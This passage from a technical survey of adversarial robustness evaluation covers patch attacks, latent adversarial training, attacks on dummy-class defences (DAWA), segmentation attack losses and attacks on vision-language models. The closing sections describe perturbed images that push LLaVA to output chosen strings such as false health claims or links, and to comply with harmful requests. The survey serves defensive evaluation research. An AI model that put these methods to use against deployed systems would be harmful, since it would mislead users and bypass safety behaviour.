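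Researchers can use the patches to guess which ordinary objects will fool the classifier, then test those guesses. Patches that made the classifier label bees as flies often contained coloured circles, so Casper and colleagues pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". A pixel-level patch for the same error looked like a fine pattern without clear objects and would not have led them to this test.

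Some patches also work when printed and photographed. The researchers generated 100 patches, printed the ten with the highest average confidence in the target class, and photographed each beside nine different objects. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was 31.2% in these photos, more than half of its value in the digital tests. Small pixel changes also have to survive printing, lighting and the camera, which is difficult without a visible pattern.

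None of these figures is a robust accuracy in the earlier sense, because the attacks allow different changes to the image. The patch attacker can change pixels in the patch to any colour, far beyond a limit of 4/255 or 8/255, but can't alter the rest of the image, whereas an ordinary ℓ∞ attacker can change the whole image, but only slightly. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so a model could resist one attacker and fail against the other.

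The success criterion also differs. When ε is small, researchers assume that the correct label stays the same. Casper and colleagues instead count an attack as successful if the classifier disagrees with an oracle, such as a person looking at the new image. This can be hard to judge. One patch meant to cause the label "pufferfish" looked like a crane, and the classifier also labelled it a crane when given the patch alone. But the patch had some of a pufferfish's colours and texture, which may become more prominent when the patch is small. If a patch resembles its target class, the classifier's label is less clearly a mistake.

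The researchers also selected their patches and example photographs. For the main comparison of patch methods, they kept generating patches until they had 250 that the classifier did not label as the target class when shown alone. For the pasted objects, they usually tried up to ten pictures of an object and displayed the six photographs, out of 50, where confidence rose most. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often an attacker would succeed on a random image.

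A researcher could define a patch threat model and measure robust accuracy under it, using the same patch size and success criterion for every classifier. Searching for a separate patch for each image would usually give a tighter bound than searching for one patch that works on all of them.

### Changing the activations directly

An attack can also perturb the model's activations instead of the image. Let φ be the layers up to some point and g the layers after it, so the model computes g(φ(x)) for an image x. The attack searches for a small change δ that makes g(φ(x) + δ) wrong. Its main use is in latent adversarial training, which trains a model to give the right answer despite such changes.

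*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers* found that the inner layers of adversarially trained networks were still highly vulnerable to attacks on internal features, and that training against these attacks made the whole model more robust on datasets including CIFAR-10 and MNIST. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) perturbs the input and the hidden layers together, using one gradient step. In a toy problem with a robust feature and a fragile one, standard single-step adversarial training still relied heavily on the fragile feature, while this method learned to use the robust one.

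By 2024, researchers were applying both untargeted and targeted latent adversarial training to language models. In the untargeted form, they search for activation changes that make the desired answer less likely, while in the targeted form they search for changes that make a particular unwanted answer more likely. Both can expose a model to failures during training even if nobody knows an input that would cause them.

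An attack on internal activations may cause an error that no input can cause. Suppose a layer copies a single input value x into two activations, (x, x), and the later layers make an error only if the first activation exceeds the second by more than 0.15. An attacker can change the input from 0 to any value between −0.1 and 0.1. The two activations are always equal, so the model is robust to any change in the input. But an attack that can change each activation separately by up to 0.1 can reach (0.1, −0.1), where the difference is 0.2 and the model makes an error.

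The size of the allowed change is also hard to compare between models. If we divide a layer's activations by ten and multiply the next layer's weights by ten, the model gives the same output for every image, but an activation change of 0.1 now has ten times as much effect. Two versions of the same classifier could therefore receive very different robustness scores under the same limit on activation changes.

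Accuracy under a latent attack is in general neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy. It can be too low because the attack reaches activations that no allowed image produces, or too high because its limit excludes activations that allowed images do produce. However, the model is robust on an image if the latent limit covers every activation that allowed versions of the image can produce, and a proof, not just a failed gradient search, rules out errors everywhere within that limit.

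## When an error is not simply another class

The attacks described so far succeed on an image when they change the model's highest-scoring class. This criterion is wrong or incomplete for some models. The system may convert the new class back into the correct answer, or the output may be a map of labels or a sentence instead of a single class.

### Classifiers with dummy classes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, gave a classifier a second, "dummy" output for every class. A ten-class network then has twenty logits, including one for "cat" and one for "dummy cat". If a dummy class scores highest, the system outputs the matching real class, so "dummy cat" becomes "cat".

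Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give an attacked image the same label as the original. Wang and colleagues found that up to 40% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images fooled networks trained in several different ways. They concluded that requiring the same label is too strict and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Their method, DUCAT, relaxes this requirement late in training. The network learns to assign an unmodified cat picture a 75% probability of "cat" and 25% of "dummy cat", and an attacked cat picture a 100% probability of "dummy cat".

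Adding DUCAT to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on unmodified images from 82.92% to 88.81%. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, accuracy rose from 46.74% to 58.61%, a very large gain for a method that changes the last layer and the training labels.

The training labels also explain why standard attacks do badly. Suppose the network has learned them perfectly, so that only "cat" and "dummy cat" have non-zero probability on an unmodified cat picture. Maximising cross-entropy then raises only the "dummy cat" logit. The margin and DLR losses do the same, because "dummy cat" is the runner-up. The attack soon makes "dummy cat" the highest-scoring class, but the final answer is still "cat".

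With C real classes, let y + C be the dummy version of the correct class y. The final answer is wrong only if some other output beats both of them, so the margin that matters is

M′ = max over i ∉ {y, y + C} of z_i − max( z_y, z_(y+C) ).

The invented logits below are for a cat picture and two points an attacker could reach.

| | Original image | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 2 | 3 |
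| Dummy cat | 3 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Highest other output | 2 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary margin loss | −2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| M′ | −3 | −5 | 0.2 |
| Final answer | Cat | Cat | Wrong |

An attack that maximises the ordinary margin loss scores A above B, even though A is further from a real error than the original image was. An attack that stops as soon as the top output changes would also stop at A. Naming a target doesn't fully solve the problem, because a targeted DLR search towards "dog" compares "dog" with "cat", and that comparison doesn't lower "dummy cat".

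Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker with full knowledge of the network would still not know the mapping from dummy to real classes, because it runs outside the network and its order could be shuffled. They concede that an attacker could infer it from repeated queries. A few queries might be enough, since the training labels make each dummy class the likely runner-up on unmodified images of its real class. In any case, whether an allowed image produces a wrong final answer doesn't depend on what the attacker knows.

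They also tried PGD with one random target per image, which was weaker than untargeted PGD on every model. As with the random targets discussed earlier, this is little evidence of how a search over all classes would perform. But the experiment does give a reason for caution, because DUCAT's apparent benefit depended on the attack objective. Under untargeted PGD with ten steps, adding DUCAT to standard adversarial training appeared to raise robust accuracy from 51.81% to 65.10%, but under random targets drawn from the real classes, it lowered robust accuracy from 73.02% to 70.23%.

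### An attack on both outputs

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed a loss that lowers the correct class and its dummy together. It is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses,

L = α · CE(z/g, y) + (1 − α) · CE(z/g, y + C),

where g is the current gap between the two highest logits, as in Yu and Xu's rescaled loss. The weight is

α = 1 / (1 + exp( −c · (z_y − z_(y+C)) )),

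and the attack treats both g and α as constants when it computes the gradient. After each step, it checks M′ instead of the network's raw label.

The constant c controls how sharply the weight moves from one output to the other. On the model trained with standard adversarial training and DUCAT, the attack was strongest at c ≈ 2. In the example above, this value gives α = 0.98 at the original image, so the loss mostly lowers "cat". At point A, α is about 0.0003, so nearly all the weight is on lowering "dummy cat".

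The formula also shows why a gradual change of weight helps. While "cat" and "dummy cat" are the two highest outputs, the rescaling puts them 1 apart, so the higher one has 73% of their combined probability. If their actual gap is 1/c, α matches that share, and the gradient lowers both logits and raises all the others. The gradient narrows a wider gap and widens a narrower one, so the loss tends to keep the two about 1/c apart while it pushes both down. With c = 100, that gap would be only 0.01, and dividing by it would leave the other classes with almost no probability and almost no upward push. Yu and colleagues found that the attack became weaker when c was large.

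A multi-target version combines this search with searches towards chosen wrong classes. Each targeted search raises the scores of both the target class and its dummy, since either gives the same wrong answer. The table shows robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 for three kinds of adversarial training combined with DUCAT. The last column gives the AutoAttack result that Wang and colleagues reported for the same training without dummy classes.

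| Training with DUCAT | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, multi-target, 1,000 steps | Without dummy classes, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% | 46.74% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% | 46.70% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% | 47.72% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% | 25.02% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% | 25.00% |
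| CIFAR-100, Consistency | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% | 25.39% |

All six models with dummy classes looked more robust than their counterparts under AutoAttack, but under DAWA they are 7 to 17 points less robust. DUCAT still improves accuracy on unmodified images, but it reduces robustness.

Matching the loss to the success criterion mattered more than adding targets. Untargeted DAWA lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 26.6 points more than AutoAttack, with about a fiftieth of the steps. The multi-target version lowered it by another 0.8 to 6.0 points, with ten times as many steps as the untargeted one. The ordinary margin loss, usually a good choice, did especially poorly here. It left the first model in the table with 73.03% accuracy, compared with 62.71% for cross-entropy, as we would expect if the runner-up is nearly always the dummy class.

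The exact figures are less certain than the size of the drop. The AutoAttack column repeats averages that Wang and colleagues published for three training runs. For the first model, a chart in the DAWA paper gives 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under multi-target DAWA, perhaps from a single run. The drop is about 30 points in both the table and the chart.

A simpler test could also separate the effect of the criterion from that of the new loss. Merging each pair of logits into u_i = max(z_i, z_(i+C)) turns the defended system into an ordinary C-class classifier whose usual margin loss is exactly M′, so AutoAttack could run on it unchanged. Yu and colleagues compare DAWA only with attacks that push away from the true class alone, so their results don't show how much of DAWA's advantage AutoAttack would recover on the merged logits.

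### One loss for many pixels

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as "road" or "sky", to every pixel of an image. An attack has to find a single perturbation of the image that makes the model misclassify as many pixels as possible. If one attack causes errors in the left half of an image and another causes errors in the right half, we can't add their errors together, because there may be no single perturbation that causes both.

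The obvious loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses of all pixels. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) explain that this works badly because the gradient of cross-entropy grows as the probability of the correct class falls, so pixels that are already misclassified have the most influence on the next step. This does no harm in image classification, where the attack can stop at the first error, but in segmentation the attack keeps increasing the loss on misclassified pixels while others remain correct.

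They propose three replacements:

- The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. If p is the probability of the correct class, it equals ln 2 + ½[ p ln p − (1 + p) ln(1 + p) ]. Its gradient with respect to the logits goes to zero as p goes to zero, so badly misclassified pixels lose their influence.
- Masked cross-entropy, which leaves out every pixel that is currently wrong. A pixel can therefore become correct again unnoticed, then re-enter the loss, and the search may oscillate.
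- Balanced masked cross-entropy, which also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training images.

The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the correct class's logit at three pixels, calculated from the formulas.

| Pixel | Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Masked cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.05 |
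| Correct, uncertain | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.118 | 0.40 |
| Already wrong | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.023 | 0 |

The uncertain pixel is the one most worth attacking. The misclassified pixel has about two and a half times as much influence as the uncertain one under cross-entropy, but about a fifth as much under the Jensen–Shannon loss.

The balanced loss exists because segmentation has two common success measures. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right class. Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, first computes a score for each class s,

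IoU_s = TP_s / (TP_s + FP_s + FN_s),

from the numbers of true positive, false positive and false negative pixels in the whole test set, and then averages over classes. A small class counts as much as a large one. Since an attack works on one image at a time, it can't optimise this score directly. But dropping FP_s from the denominator can only raise the score and leaves the accuracy on class s, so average class accuracy is an upper bound on mIoU. Lowering that bound means giving each pixel a weight of one over the size of its class.

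Croce and colleagues combine the three losses in an ensemble called SEA. For each loss, SEA runs APGD for 300 steps, starting with twice the allowed perturbation size, then one and a half times, and finally the limit itself. The table gives results on the PASCAL-VOC dataset for a robustly trained model that has 92.7% accuracy and 75.9% mIoU before the attack. CosPGD and SegPGD are earlier segmentation attacks, also run for 300 steps.

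| Attack | Accuracy, ε = 8/255 | mIoU, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy, ε = 12/255 | mIoU, ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 77.8% | 47.3% | 56.6% | 26.4% |
| SegPGD | 74.2% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 15.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 73.9% | 41.3% | 38.6% | 15.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 74.0% | 40.6% | 31.5% | 10.3% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 77.4% | 38.4% | 36.9% | 6.7% |
| SEA | 71.7% | 34.6% | 28.1% | 5.5% |

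At 8/255, the balanced loss is one of the weakest attacks on accuracy and the strongest single attack on mIoU. At 4/255 on the same model, accuracy stays between 88.7% and 90.4% under all five single attacks, so the choice of attack matters less when an attacker can flip few pixels. Across 18 combinations of model and ε, the balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of the five 15 times, while plain masked cross-entropy gave the lowest accuracy 11 times. SEA takes three times as many steps as any single attack, which accounts for some of its lead.

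Combining attacks is also harder than in classification. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging attack on each image. For mIoU, changing the attack on one image alters the totals for the whole test set, so finding the best combination would require searching every possible assignment of attacks to images. Croce and colleagues start with the best single attack and go through the images in random order, switching an image to another attack whenever this lowers mIoU. This usually settles within five to ten rounds. The resulting mIoU may not be the lowest possible, but it is still a valid upper bound on the lowest value. SEA has no gradient-free attack, so it could overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks gradients.

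In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) later tested well-known robust segmentation models with new attacks and the strongest existing ones. Different models were often vulnerable to different attacks, which supports using an ensemble of attacks. They also found that small objects are often easier to attack even when large ones are robust, and that current metrics don't show this. For example, a model could keep a high pixel accuracy under attack while misclassifying most of the pedestrians in a street scene.

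### Models that answer in text

Vision-language models take an image, usually with a question, and answer in words. Many of them use the image encoder of CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. CLIP can classify an image by choosing the class description whose vector is closest in direction to the image's vector, and the usual attacks then apply. Written answers differ from class labels because many wordings may be correct.

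In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested such models with two success criteria. In the untargeted test, they used APGD to push the model away from reference captions or answers, using several references for each image, one at a time. They dropped images whose score fell below a threshold and ran a slower attack at higher numerical precision on the rest. For questions about images, they also ran attacks towards chosen wrong answers, but the score still depended only on how well the output matched the references.

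This test has a problem similar to the one with dummy classes. If an attack makes "a busy street with many people" less likely, the model may answer "a crowd on a city road", which is just as good. Several references reduce this problem but can't cover every paraphrase.

In the other test, the attacker wants the model to output an exact string, such as a false health claim or a link to a website. The attack succeeds only if the whole string appears in the answer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six strings on 25 images each, with 10,000 steps per attack, because attacks with 500 steps succeeded much less often.

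They ran both tests on LLaVA, a model with a CLIP encoder, and on versions with more robust encoders. TeCoA trains the encoder on ImageNet images altered to make CLIP misclassify them. Their own method, FARE, uses no labels and trains on images altered to move the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value. The number after each name in the table is the limit on pixel changes during training, in units of 1/255. The average score combines caption scores and question-answering accuracy across four datasets.

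| Encoder | Average score, no attack | Average score, untargeted attack, ε = 4/255 | Target string produced, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| TeCoA 2 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 3.3% |
| FARE 2 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 2.0% |
| TeCoA 4 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 0% |
| FARE 4 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 0% |

Schlarmann and colleagues describe the last two encoders as completely robust to the targeted attacks. Under the untargeted attack, the same encoders lose more than half of their average score. Both results can be true because making a model produce one exact sentence is far harder than making its answer worse. In one failed attempt, the attack was meant to make LLaVA with the TeCoA 4 encoder caption a photograph of a yellow train with financial advice. The model instead described a yellow bus at a gas station, so the attack missed its target but the user still got a wrong answer.

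The zero success rate is also uncertain, because it comes from 150 attempts per encoder with six strings. A stronger search or an easier string might succeed.

The choice of criterion can reverse the ranking of two defences. When CLIP classifies ImageNet pictures under attack at ε = 4/255, TeCoA 2 keeps 37.3% accuracy and FARE 2 keeps 16.6%. Inside LLaVA, FARE 2 is slightly better in both tests. TeCoA was trained against classification errors on ImageNet, so it has an advantage when the attack targets ImageNet classification.

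*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) contrasts the same two training objectives and proposes a third way to train CLIP, guided by higher-quality text. FARE's objective is a feature-level attack, which moves an image's vector. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small movement limits how much the image's similarity to any text can change. However, even a large movement is not itself an error, because the answer may still be correct.

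They also measured whether an altered image made LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, it complied with 12 of 40 requests when the image was unaltered and 24 when the attacker could change pixel values by up to 16/255. With FARE 4, it complied with 13 and 15. They call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. For language models that take only text, testing for one fixed target reply likewise covers only one way of failing.
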